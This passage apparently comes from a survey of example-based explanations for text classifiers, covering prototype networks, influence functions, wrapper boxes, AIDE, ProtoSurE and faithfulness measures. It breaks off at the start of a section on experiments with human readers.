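When a prototype network wins by a wide margin, the model it is compared with often looks weak. Friedrich and colleagues report that adding prototypes raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 61.5% to 75.5%, but 61.5% is a poor result for BERT on this task. Wei and Zhu compare their network with the language model MPNet, which scored below a classifier based on simple word counts on IMDB (84.6% against 87.7%), so MPNet was probably not properly trained for the task.

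ProtoLens's lead over ProtoryNet has a similar weakness, because Wei and Zhu's figures for ProtoryNet come from the version whose encoder Hong and colleagues left untrained. The retrained version scored 91.4% on IMDB, slightly above ProtoLens, and matched it on Yelp, but ProtoLens scored higher on the other three review datasets that both papers used. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT that Hong and colleagues trained as their black-box comparison, scored higher than ProtoLens on all five.

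The results for proto-lm are more convincing. Xie and colleagues tested it with five encoders on up to seven tasks, and it was never more than 0.9 points behind the ordinary models. However, they tuned their own network for each task but took most of the ordinary models' scores from earlier papers. ProtoryNet with a retrained encoder was 1.9 points behind DistilBERT on average.

Networks with a retrained encoder or many prototypes seem to lose one or two points of accuracy. The result on toxic comments suggests that the loss can be larger in the strictest design, which bases the whole decision on ten real texts. That design also gives the reader the most exact explanation, so the most accurate networks tend not to be the ones with the most literal examples.

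### Letting users edit the prototypes

Each prototype is a separate part of the network, so a user who dislikes one can change it. Friedrich and colleagues built an interactive version, iProto-Trex, for this purpose. Users who know what change they want can remove a prototype, add one, or replace one with a sentence of their own, and the network then retrains its last layer. Users who are dissatisfied but don't know what to change can keep the prototypes they like and have the network relearn the others. Users can also shorten a long prototype, as long as the cosine similarity between the old and new versions stays above a threshold, initially 0.8.

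Users can also make a softer replacement by suggesting a sentence and stating a certainty between 0 and 1. Training then moves the prototype towards the suggestion until their similarity reaches that level. In a demonstration, the suggestion "They offer a bad service" was meant to replace a rambling complaint about customer service and safety features. At a certainty of 0.5, the suggestion had no effect of its own, because any two clearly negative prototypes already had a similarity above 0.5. At 0.9 the prototype became a different complaint, and at 1.0 it became the user's sentence.

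Accuracy was 93.64% before the edit and 93.79% after the full replacement. Friedrich and colleagues welcome this result because it means users can have the explanations they prefer without losing accuracy. But deleting the rambling complaint altogether still gave 93.61%, although they had picked it as an influential prototype. Once the last layer has retrained, the remaining prototypes can evidently compensate almost fully for its absence. Since the network classifies about equally well with either sentence or with neither, readers have little reason to think that the one displayed captures what makes a review negative.

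Editing some prototypes also changes the weights of unedited ones. After the prototypes were shortened in the example about good food and kind service, the "hidden gem" review dropped out of the top four. "Service was great and food was awesome" moved up to first place. Its similarity was still 0.84, but its class weight had grown from 3.04 to 5.02.

For the restaurant review, "They offer a bad service" replaced the complaint about being a bother as the top prototype. The complaint had supplied 70% of the combined importance of the three prototypes shown, while the new sentence supplied 38%, barely more than the second prototype. The new sentence is shorter and clearer, but someone who reads only the top prototype now sees less of the basis for the decision.

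Friedrich and colleagues report no study comparing how well people understand the classifier with edited prototypes, the original ones, or word weights. They consider the edited prototypes easier to interpret, but this is their own judgement of their examples. An edited prototype is still part of the calculation, but because the user wrote it, it is no longer evidence of what the classifier picked out from its training data.

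## Choosing examples after training, and how examples are displayed

A prototype network needs a special design and its own training, and most text classifiers weren't built that way. Anyone with the training data can still search it for examples that explain an ordinary classifier's decision. They can look for texts that resemble the input or for texts whose inclusion in the training data changed the decision, and these may well be different texts. For example, the complaint "They literally treat you like you are bothering them" may closely resemble a new complaint about a restaurant, but if the training data contain two hundred similar complaints, the classifier would probably reach the same decision without that one.

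### Texts that resemble the input

A nearest-neighbour search is the simplest method. It converts every training text into an embedding, usually the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final layer, and returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the input's.

The embeddings should come from the classifier itself. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, studied a classifier for natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Such classifiers often answer yes just because the two sentences share many words. For inputs where the classifier wrongly answered yes, the nearest training example in the classifier's embedding space had an average word overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for a random example. With a general-purpose sentence encoder, the overlap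 was only 0.39, so those neighbours did not reveal the fault.

### Texts that changed the decision

Resemblance doesn't show that a text had any effect on training. The direct way to measure its effect is to delete the text, retrain the classifier and see how the decision changes, but this would take one retraining for every training text. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from robust statistics. The influence of a training text $z$ on the decision about an input $z_t$ is

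$$I(z,z_t)=-\nabla_\theta L(z_t,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained classifier's parameters. The first gradient describes how the loss on the input would respond to a small change in each parameter. The last one describes the same for the training text, and it is large when the classifier fits that text badly. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which records how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the parameters. Its inverse gives more weight to changes that meet little resistance.

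The product, $I$, estimates how the loss on the input would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training. A negative value means the loss would fall, so $z$ supports the decision, and a positive value means $z$ opposes it. Deleting $z$ from the $n$ training texts changes the loss by about $-I/n$. Some later papers reverse the sign, so that a positive score means $z$ supports the decision.

Even this shortcut is impractical to compute exactly. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that storing it for a BERT classifier would take about 12 petabytes. In practice, researchers estimate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without building the matrix, and often include only the last few layers. The formula also assumes a strictly convex loss, which has at most one minimum, as *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*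 (2020) points out, but neural networks don't have such a loss.

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) checked whether the estimates still work for BERT. They trained classifiers on 10,000 examples, removed the 10% that most supported a given decision, and retrained. The classifier's confidence in that decision fell by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and hardly changed it for inference. The estimates evidently contain real information, but because this check removes a thousand texts at once, it doesn't show that the top three or four, which are all a reader would see, made any difference.

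### How far the methods agree

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared how different methods rank the same training texts. Influence scores for the top five layers of BERT gave nearly the same ranking as scores for the last layer alone, and leaving out the Hessian made little difference. But nearest-neighbour rankings correlated only modestly with influence rankings, so readers will usually see different examples depending on whether they ask for similar texts or influential ones.

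It is less clear which examples are better. Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the top-ranked texts for each of 50 inputs, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the original label:

| Texts removed | Sentiment, 50 texts | Sentiment, 500 texts | Inference, 50 texts | Inference, 500 texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
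| Nearest by cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Most influential (last layer) | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |

Nearest neighbours do about as well as influence functions here, although they are defined without reference to training. They are also faster to find. Computing influence scores for the top five layers took about five minutes per input, while a similarity search took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

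For anyone who wants to show people a few examples, the difference between removing 50 texts and removing 500 seems more important than the difference between methods. The sentiment classifier had 6,920 training texts. Removing the 50 nearest or most influential barely changed its output, and several of these results are hard to distinguish from those of random removal. The classifier's decisions apparently depend on hundreds of texts, so a display of five can illustrate only part of the basis for a decision.

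### Wrapper boxes

Both methods explain the classifier without changing it. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a neural network as usual, but then replace its final layer with a simple classifier that uses the network's embeddings to predict labels from training examples. They tried three such classifiers. The first takes a vote among the input's $k$ nearest neighbours. The second is a decision tree, which sorts the input into a group of training examples and takes a vote there. The third, L-means, divides the training data into as many clusters as there are labels and gives the input the label of the nearest cluster.

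A reader can see exactly which training examples determined the label, as in a prototype network, but no new encoder has to be trained. Su and colleagues say that the examples explain the wrapper, not the original network. The two can label the same input differently, so someone who wants to understand a classifier already in use would have to replace it with the wrapper.

This replacement changed accuracy by less than 1% in 17 of 18 combinations of encoder, wrapper and task. On the toxic language data set, however, accuracy understates the loss in performance, because only about a quarter of the statements are toxic. With the encoder DeBERTa, the decision tree left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced recall, the share of toxic statements it caught, by 11.9%.

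Su and colleagues also counted how many training examples one would have to remove to change a wrapper's decision. On toxic language, the median was 211 for the nearest-neighbour wrapper and 6,377, most of the training set, for L-means. So even when readers know exactly which examples a wrapper used, removing any one of them may not change the decision.

### Why the highest-scoring examples make a poor set

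With influence functions, explaining a prediction by showing the highest-scoring examples often fails because the same few texts come up for every input. Mislabelled or ambiguous texts have a high training loss and therefore large gradients, which raise their influence scores whatever the input is.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues demonstrated this by using each sentiment training text as the input and checking whether each method ranked that same text first. Nearest neighbours by cosine or Euclidean distance did so every time. Plain influence functions did so for 0.01% of the texts, about one text in the whole training set, as one would expect from a method that always returns the same answer. Dividing out the size of the gradients raised the figure to about 96%.

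The top examples can also repeat one another. In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) explain why a classifier labelled a text message about a "secret admirer" as spam. The four most influential training texts are copies of the same message with different phone numbers. All four are relevant, but the reader learns nothing from the last three. Nearest neighbours are probably at least as prone to this, since texts very close to the input are also close to each other.

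### How AIDE chooses examples

AIDE first computes the influence of every training text and discards all but the extreme scores. It then sorts the remaining texts into four groups according to whether they support or oppose the decision and whether they have the same label as the input:

| | Same label as the input | Different label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the decision | Support | Support by contrast |
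| Opposes the decision | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

From each group's candidates $S_q$, it picks the set $E$ of $k$ texts that maximises

$$\sum_{z\in E}\bigl(\alpha\,|I(z,z_t)|+\beta\,P(z,z_t)\bigr)+\gamma\,D(E)$$

$P$ is the cosine similarity between a training text and the input, and $D$ is one minus the average similarity among the chosen texts. Nematov and colleagues set $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.5$ after trying various values. So for texts that pass the filter for extreme influence, similarity to the input counts four times as much as the influence score.

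For the secret admirer message, AIDE shows only one of the near-copies and a different dating advertisement. As support by contrast, it shows harmless messages such as "i have a date on sunday with will". From these, the reader can see that mentioning dating isn't enough to make a message spam, which the four copies could not show.

AIDE also found examples that explain a decision individual words could not explain. The classifier labelled a joke about old ladies with tattoos as spam. The joke contains no typical spam words, so word weights would probably leave the reader puzzled. The supporting examples were other jokes and sayings that annotators had labelled as spam in the training data.

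Unusual texts are sometimes the examples a reader needs. In one test, Nematov and colleagues added French messages to the training data, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as harmless. When they asked for an explanation of a French message, 99% of AIDE's supporting examples were French, compared with 93% for plain influence functions and 59% for RelatIF, a method that gives less weight to texts with a high loss. RelatIF avoids showing the same outliers for every input, but it also leaves out relevant ones.

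AIDE displays different groups of examples depending on the user's purpose. It shows both kinds of supporting example for a correct decision, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one. The user therefore has to know whether the decision is correct before choosing a display. This suits a developer looking for errors, but not someone who wants to use the examples to judge whether the classifier is right.

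### Measuring a whole set of examples

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a score for the chosen set as a whole, which they call selection relevance. It measures how well the gradients of the chosen examples, mixed together, reproduce the gradient of the text to be explained:

$$\xi=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g-At\rVert^2}$$

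Here $g$ is the gradient to be reproduced, the columns of $A$ are the gradients of the chosen examples, and $t$ contains their weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one. Schoenegger and Roth report the score in decibels. At 0 dB, the examples are no better than a vector of zeros. Copies of one message score poorly unless that message scores well alone, because mixing copies adds nothing.

The tests of the score used text-generating language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to classifiers. For sets of ten, the most influential examples scored between −22 and −23 dB under both influence estimates, while random examples scored −2.6 dB. Examples chosen by BM25, a search formula that counts shared words, scored +22 dB.

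Schoenegger and Roth also tried to improve the sets by rewarding coverage. Their method takes the 100 highest-ranked examples and picks a few so that each of the 100 is close to at least one of the picks. This raised the scores of the influential examples by a few decibels, but they remained well below random choice. With BM25, weighting rank and coverage equally raised the score from 22 to 30 dB.

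Among the sets based on influence estimates, only the *least* influential examples beat random choice, at about −0.1 dB. This strange result casts some doubt on the measure. Schoenegger and Roth consider it desirable because such examples are the least likely to push the model away from its original output. A simpler explanation may be that the weights must add up to one, so the mixture can't shrink a large gradient. Examples with tiny gradients then score close to zero decibels because those gradients are close to a vector of zeros, and a reader would learn very little from such examples.

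When the selection relevance score is above zero, it seems to track how training on a chosen set affects the model. Schoenegger and Roth trained the model for one more step on each set and measured how much more likely the original output became. This increase had a correlation of only 0.09 with selection relevance across all sets, but 0.58 among sets above 0 dB. They did not test the sets on readers, and they say user studies would be needed to show whether such explanations are useful.

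### How many examples to show, and how long

Choosing how many examples to show, like choosing how many prototypes a network has, involves a trade-off between a complete explanation, an accurate classifier and a readable display. Su and colleagues have not tested with users which balance works best for wrapper boxes. Schoenegger and Roth assume that people can interpret sets of up to 25 examples.

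For prototype networks, researchers can at least measure how much the displayed examples contribute. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) built such a network with 20 prototypes for film reviews. Its accuracy was 82.5%, which fell to 80.2% without the top prototype, 62.2% without the top two and 27.9% without the top three. Showing the top three examples therefore covers most of what decides the label in this network, but showing only one omits much of it.

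Several examples can also reveal a pattern that a single example can't. Han and colleagues explain why an inference classifier decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". One of the top supporting examples pairs "Because you're having fun" with an exact copy of itself, and another pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Either example alone could resemble the input in many ways. Together they suggest that the classifier relies on words shared within a pair, even though its answer happened to be correct.

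The length of examples has received less attention. Post hoc methods score whole training texts, so each example is a full text. This is convenient for text messages, but in a long review the reader has to find the relevant sentence. Shortening an example for display also has a drawback, because the classifier computed the example's embedding from the full text.

### Labels, scores and contrasting examples

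Han and colleagues show each example's label and whether it supports or opposes the decision. Readers need the labels to understand a contrasting example, but the labels also reveal the classifier's answer when most of them match it. An experiment in which people predict the classifier's answer has to account for this.

Labels can mislead when the display leaves out some of the votes. If six of a classifier's ten nearest neighbours are negative, but two of the closest three are positive, showing only those three would contradict the decision. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority matches the decision instead. This looks more consistent, but the reader can't tell a vote of six to four from a unanimous one. Printing the vote count beside the examples would easily solve this problem.

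A reader could see from similarity scores that even the closest example is far from the input. Proto-Trex displays these scores, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report testing whether the scores help readers.

Nematov and colleagues did ask people about contrasting examples, but used photographs of dogs and fish rather than texts. Their 33 volunteers ranged from master's students to professors. Depending on the volunteers' expertise and the type of decision, 80% to 100% agreed that ordinary supporting examples improved their understanding, compared with 60% to 81% for the three other groups of examples. So contrasting examples were fairly popular, though less so than ordinary ones. The volunteers only gave ratings and saw no other kind of explanation for comparison, so the study can't show whether contrast helped them understand the classifier. Its results also may not apply to text,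 which takes longer to read than a photograph takes to view.

### Highlighting words inside the examples

An example can also include word weights, to show the reader which part of it resembles the input. Fanconi and colleagues do this for their prototype network, whose prototypes they project onto real training sentences. They delete words from the input one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal most reduces the similarity to the prototypes that matter most for the decision. After ten deletions, they treat the total drop as the full similarity and highlight the smallest set of words that accounts for 75% of it. They then do the same with the prototype's words, leaving the input unchanged.

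The highlights in a prototype can therefore differ from one input to the next. One of their prototypes reads "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted". The highlight could fall on "poorly written" if the input complains about the script, or on "weakly acted" if it complains about the cast. The highlights help less when the texts share only a mood. For example, the network matched praise for "competent direction" and an "excellent cast" to "bright, intelligent, and humanly funny film", though no word in one text corresponds to a particular word in the other.

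To check the highlighted words, Fanconi and colleagues removed them from the input and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. It fell by 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for an older classifier that selects words before predicting a label. When they kept only the highlighted words, the probability fell by 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the older classifier.

These numbers are good but not very surprising. The procedure picks words because deleting them lowers the similarity to the prototypes, and the network computes its probabilities from those similarities, so the check largely repeats the selection. The older classifier is also a weak comparison because it is a different and less accurate model. A fairer test would apply other word-weighting methods to the same network. Fanconi and colleagues checked only the words in the input, so we don't know whether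 the highlights inside the prototypes are accurate. They also report no study with readers.

Highlighting words in an example works best if word weights and examples point to the same evidence, and Han and colleagues found that whether they do depends on the task. They computed a gradient-based weight for each word, deleted one word from the input, and searched again for the most influential training examples. For sentiment, deleting the word that most supported the decision changed the list the most. The new top 0.1% of examples had a 65% overlap with the old one, compared with 84% after they deleted a word of middling weight. For inference, deleting the word that most *opposed* the decision changed the list more, leaving an overlap of 33%, compared with 46% for the most supportive word. Showing word weights and examples together could therefore explain decisions about restaurant reviews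 consistently but give conflicting explanations of inference decisions.

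## Tests without people: do the explanations match the model?

People can understand an explanation that is wrong about the classifier. Suppose the coloured words suggest that a review got a negative label because of "rude", when the classifier relied on the review's length. Readers would get a clear but false idea of the classifier, and many would probably say that the colours had helped. If reviews containing "rude" also tend to be long, readers could even predict the classifier's labels fairly well.

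Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) warn in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model or hide its failures. They argue that researchers should test faithfulness automatically, because readers can't check it themselves, and that explanations which fail should not go on to studies with people. Testing first seems sensible, though an explanation that passes may still be useless to its readers.

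### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most automatic tests remove part of the input and record how the output changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text data sets in which annotators marked the words that justify each label, includes two measures of this kind that later papers have adopted. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation highlights. Then

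$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. A high comprehensiveness score means that the classifier needed those words. A low sufficiency score means that the words alone are nearly enough for the decision, so for sufficiency, confusingly, lower is better.

In an invented example, a classifier gives "The food was awful and the staff were rude" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.55 without "awful" and "rude", and 0.90 with only those two words. Highlighting both words therefore scores 0.40 for comprehensiveness and 0.05 for sufficiency. If the explanation highlights only "awful", deleting it leaves "rude", and the probability falls only to 0.90, so comprehensiveness is 0.05. But "awful" by itself still gives 0.88, a sufficiency score of 0.07, so the word is enough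 for the decision even though it is far from all the evidence.

Comprehensiveness can also give a complete explanation a lower score than a partial one. In the earlier "not bad" example, the classifier's positive score was 0.7 for both words, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 for neither. Highlighting only "not" therefore scores 0.6 for comprehensiveness, while highlighting both words scores 0.2, although the classifier used both. Both measures also have the same weakness as word weights computed by deletion, because the text that remains may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

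### Removing the prototypes themselves

Friedrich and colleagues ran two tests of Proto-Trex on film reviews, only one of which examined the prototypes. For each test review, they removed the most important prototype and had the network classify the review without it. Accuracy fell from 80.05% to 69.66% with SBERT as the encoder and from 84.57% to 49.91% with GPT-2. With prototypes that users had edited, the removal lowered accuracy to 70.76% with SBERT and 55.74% with GPT-2.

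Some fall in accuracy was expected, because the top prototype is by definition the one that adds most to the score, but the size of the fall shows how much each network depends on it. Without its top prototype, the GPT-2 network does about as well as guessing between two equally common labels, so a reader who sees only that prototype sees most of what the decision depends on. The SBERT network still gets more than two thirds of the reviews right, presumably because its other nine prototypes make up for the missing one.

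The GPT-2 network's captions only approximate its prototypes, and the removal test can't measure how closely. SBERT's captions are exact, but its top prototype matters less.

In their other test, Friedrich and colleagues removed the words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for each label. Comprehensiveness was 0.22 with SBERT and 0.12 with GPT-2, and sufficiency was −0.08 with SBERT and 0.02 with GPT-2. The negative score means that the SBERT network became more confident when it saw only the marked words. Because people chose those words, the test measures whether the network relies on the words that people would rely on. The prototypes play no part in the calculation, so a classifier without prototypes could get the same scores. Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that their networks are generally faithful therefore doesn't follow from this test.

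Xie and colleagues adapted both measures to prototypes more directly. To measure comprehensiveness, they removed the $k$% of proto-lm's prototypes most similar to each input, by setting their class weights to zero, and calculated the fraction by which the predicted label's score fell. A drop from 8 to 6, for instance, gives a comprehensiveness of 0.25. To measure sufficiency, they kept only those prototypes. They tried $k$ = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 and averaged the results over four tasks.

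Removing more of the most similar prototypes generally raised comprehensiveness, and keeping more of them improved sufficiency. In a control with the *least* similar prototypes, removing them changed the score relatively little, while keeping only them changed it a lot. So the ranking by similarity picks out prototypes that matter to the decision.

These results are still hard to apply to what a reader sees. With about 1,000 prototypes, even the smallest setting covers ten, but Xie and colleagues showed people only five. They also measured the score before softmax, and only for the predicted label. That score can fall without changing the probabilities if the scores of all the other labels fall by the same amount.

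### Prototypes that imitate a language model

Prototype networks use prototypes to classify texts, but many people now classify texts by prompting a large language model, which has no prototypes. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, explain such a model by training a prototype network to imitate it. Their method, ProtoSurE, needs a set of texts and the language model's labels for them, but not the correct labels.

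ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks. An encoder converts each sentence into an embedding $h_i$, giving more weight to tokens that mattered to the language model according to a separate word-weighting method. From there it scores each label as Proto-Trex does, but sums over the sentences $i$ as well as the prototypes $k$:

$$\ell_c=\sum_{i}\sum_{k} w_{c,k}\,\cos(h_i,p_k)$$

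The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences and then move during training. Each one is captioned with the nearest training sentence but is not projected onto it.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the sum with a hotel review. The sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for the positive label, so the sentence contributes 0.87 (0.92 × 0.95). Sentences about the staff and the breakfast contribute 0.70 and 0.45. The total is 2.02 for the positive label and 0.45 for the negative label. For simplicity, the example leaves out the smaller contributions that every sentence receives from other prototypes.

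This arithmetic is exact only for the imitation. Like LIME, ProtoSurE fits a simple model to a complicated one, so it gives up the main advantage of a built-in explanation. How much this matters depends on how often the two models agree. Wei and colleagues tested four open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model for 89.6% of texts on average. Agreement reached 98.6% for Qwen on hotel reviews but was only 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopedia entries, where about three in ten explanations lead to a label that the language model didn't choose.

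Even when the labels agree, the reasons may differ. Wei and colleagues therefore compared ProtoSurE's ranking of the sentences in a text with rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients, occlusion (a form of deletion) and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activations with those for a reference input. They removed or kept sentences according to each ranking and observed the language model's output. The averages below are for three of the four models, over all four data sets:

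| Measure | Better if | Best word-weight method | ProtoSurE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.138 (integrated gradients) | 0.175 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.151 (integrated gradients, occlusion) | 0.130 |
| Share of the text removed before the label changes | lower | 0.722 (integrated gradients) | 0.700 |
| Share of labels that change without the top sentence | higher | 0.132 (integrated gradients) | 0.165 |
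| Rank correlation when deleting sentences | higher | 0.092 (occlusion) | 0.100 |
| Rank correlation when inserting sentences | higher | 0.327 (integrated gradients) | 0.335 |

For comprehensiveness, Wei and colleagues print an average of 0.192, but their twelve individual results average 0.175.

ProtoSurE has the best average on every measure, but several of the margins are small, and the claim that it is consistently better than the alternatives is too strong. When one sentence is removed to change the label, most of ProtoSurE's lead comes from Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model. For Qwen, integrated gradients and occlusion did slightly better than ProtoSurE on two of the four data sets. Occlusion also had a slightly better average rank on the deletion correlation (1.83 against 1.92). In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Explain* (2025), ProtoSurE's average rank over all four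 models ranges from 1.00 to 2.12, depending on the measure.

Wei and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE again had the best scores, but all the methods did poorly, so its rankings may still not be faithful to the model. Its comprehensiveness was 0.005, which means that removing the sentences it ranked highest hardly changed the model's confidence. All the deletion correlations were negative, including ProtoSurE's at −0.239.

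### Are these measures fair to both kinds of explanation?

The comparison favours ProtoSurE in one respect, because Wei and colleagues combined the word weights within each sentence so that every method would rank sentences. The methods needed a common scale, but combining the weights loses the precision they are meant to provide. In "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable", the weights of "stunning" and "predictable" could cancel out, making the sentence look unimportant although both words mattered. ProtoSurE is also trained on the language model's labels for each data set, and it uses word weights itself. The word weights raised its average agreement with Llama-3.1-8B only slightly, from 91.1% to 91.9%.

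A more serious problem is that these measures test only whether ProtoSurE ranks the sentences of the *input* correctly, not the prototypes that a reader would see. Someone could replace every caption with a random sentence from the training data, and all the scores in the table would stay the same. The results are good evidence that ProtoSurE finds the sentences a language model relied on, but no evidence that the model relied on them because they resemble the prototypes.

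Faithfulness scores also generally improved with more prototypes when Wei and colleagues varied the number from 10 to 4,000 for Llama-3.1-8B on two data sets. They suggest that more prototypes capture finer distinctions, but 4,000 is too many for a person to read. The number of training texts matters less. On hotel reviews, 128 texts gave 96.5% agreement, compared with 98.4% for 1,024. Wei and colleagues also describe the explanations as easy for people to understand, but none of their five research questions involves readers.

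### How faithful are highlights?

Sun and colleagues made a more careful comparison, though only among highlights. They compared weights for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases, each computed with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. The classifiers were BERT and BART, trained on natural language inference and fact-checking. An explanation that highlights more text has an unfair advantage in a removal test, so they removed or kept the same number of tokens for every method. They measured how often the label changed, not how far the probability moved.

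Single tokens were the most comprehensive in 7 of 12 comparisons, and pairs of tokens in the other 5. Phrase pairs were never the most comprehensive, probably because a phrase includes words that aren't needed for the prediction. For sufficiency, phrase pairs did best in 7 of 12 comparisons and single tokens in 3. A phrase keeps enough context for the model to classify it, which is also an argument for showing whole sentences.

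Single-token highlights beat a random choice of tokens on both measures every time, so they contain information about the classifier. Their scores depended a good deal on the method used to compute them, and no method was best throughout. For comprehensiveness, attention worked best with BERT and Shapley values worked best with BART. Readers who don't know which method produced the highlights have little basis for deciding how far to trust them.

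Sun and colleagues compared these highlights with words that annotators had marked. Single-token highlights often agreed with the annotators less than random tokens did. For BERT on fact-checking, random tokens scored 63.1%, while the three kinds of single-token highlights scored between 56.9% and 61.1%. This suggests that faithful highlights can be quite different from the words people would mark, which is another reason to doubt that Friedrich and colleagues' test with human-marked words measures faithfulness.

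Sun and colleagues also tried to replace human readers with a model. They trained a second classifier to predict the first one's labels, with and without the highlights in the text. For BERT on inference, highlighting phrase pairs from integrated gradients raised the second classifier's F1 score from 84.7 to 88.9, compared with 86.0 for single tokens. Phrase pairs helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons.

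This is an easy way to find out whether highlights carry usable information, but it seems a poor substitute for testing people. Adding the highlighted words at the end of the text, instead of marking them in place, helped the BERT models and hurt the BART models. Formatting may well affect people too, but there is no reason to expect it to affect them in the same way.

### Similar to the network, similar to the reader?

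A prototype can pass a removal test even if readers misjudge why it resembles the input. The sums in a prototype network are exact, but the similarities they combine come from an opaque encoder. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying language model limits how interpretable proto-lm can be.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated the problem in the image network of Chen and colleagues, who had reported that the image patches nearest to a prototype generally share a concept, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the explanations work only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They showed that the network can score patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

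In one experiment, they took photographs of birds in which the network had sensibly matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head. They changed the pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, to move the match elsewhere. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach with high similarity and still classified the bird correctly. The attack worked for at least one of the top five prototypes in 99.5% of 200 test images with one encoder and 93.0% with another.

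In the other experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species, as might happen if the images came from different sources. The network matched compressed test images of those species to plausible prototypes, but the similarities dropped sharply for the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person. Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test images had the same compression as the training images, and 45% to 50% when none of them were compressed. Someone looking at two similar birds would naturally assume that the plumage had produced the match, and nothing in the display would suggest the compression.

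A removal test would not catch this error. The network uses the prototype, so removing it would change the output even though the reader is wrong about what the prototype detects.

The first experiment arguably shows little about ordinary use, because someone has to design the noise. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. As one remedy, they trained the model on deliberately altered images, which reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0% but lowered accuracy on normal images by about 20 points. They also tried compressing a random half of the training images. This made the similarities much more stable and raised accuracy on uncompressed images to between 76% and 78%, but did not remove the problem entirely. A designer can only apply this remedy after guessing that compression is the problem.

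Another possible reply is that the requirement is too strict. A reader can learn the network's measure of similarity well enough to predict the next match without sharing it, as one can learn a friend's taste in films. This seems right when people can see the relevant feature, but it doesn't help with the compressed bird images, because no number of examples would teach a person to notice something they can't see.

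The noise experiment has no exact counterpart in text, since a reader can see every changed word, but the compression experiment does, because people overlook many things a classifier can use, such as punctuation, spelling conventions and leftover headers. For example, the nearest neighbours of mistakes by the inference classifier that Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied had unusually high word overlap. A prototype network built on such an encoder would inherit the same similarities.

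One could repeat the compression experiment on a prototype network for text by deleting the apostrophes from all the negative training reviews, then checking whether restoring them in a test review changes the review's top prototypes.

Word weights may have an advantage with faults of this kind. A misleading clue in a text is usually a token, and a highlight can mark it directly, as LIME did with "Posting". Prototypes would contain the same clue, but readers would have to notice that it recurs.

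## Experiments in which people predict the classifier

Only experiments with people can show whether readers notice a clue that recurs in several prototypes or interpret a highlighted word correctly. The most direct kind is a test of simulatability, in which people predict the classifier's output with and without an explanation.

Researchers use two versions. In forward simulation, people study some texts together with the classifier's labels, then predict its labels for new texts. In counterfactual simulation, they see one text and its label, then predict the label for an edited version. For example, they could see the complaint about being a bother and predict its label after "never" replaces "literally". Forward simulation is probably harder, because people must learn something general about the classifier, while counterfactual simulation only requires them to understand one decision well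 enough to say what would change it.

### Controls

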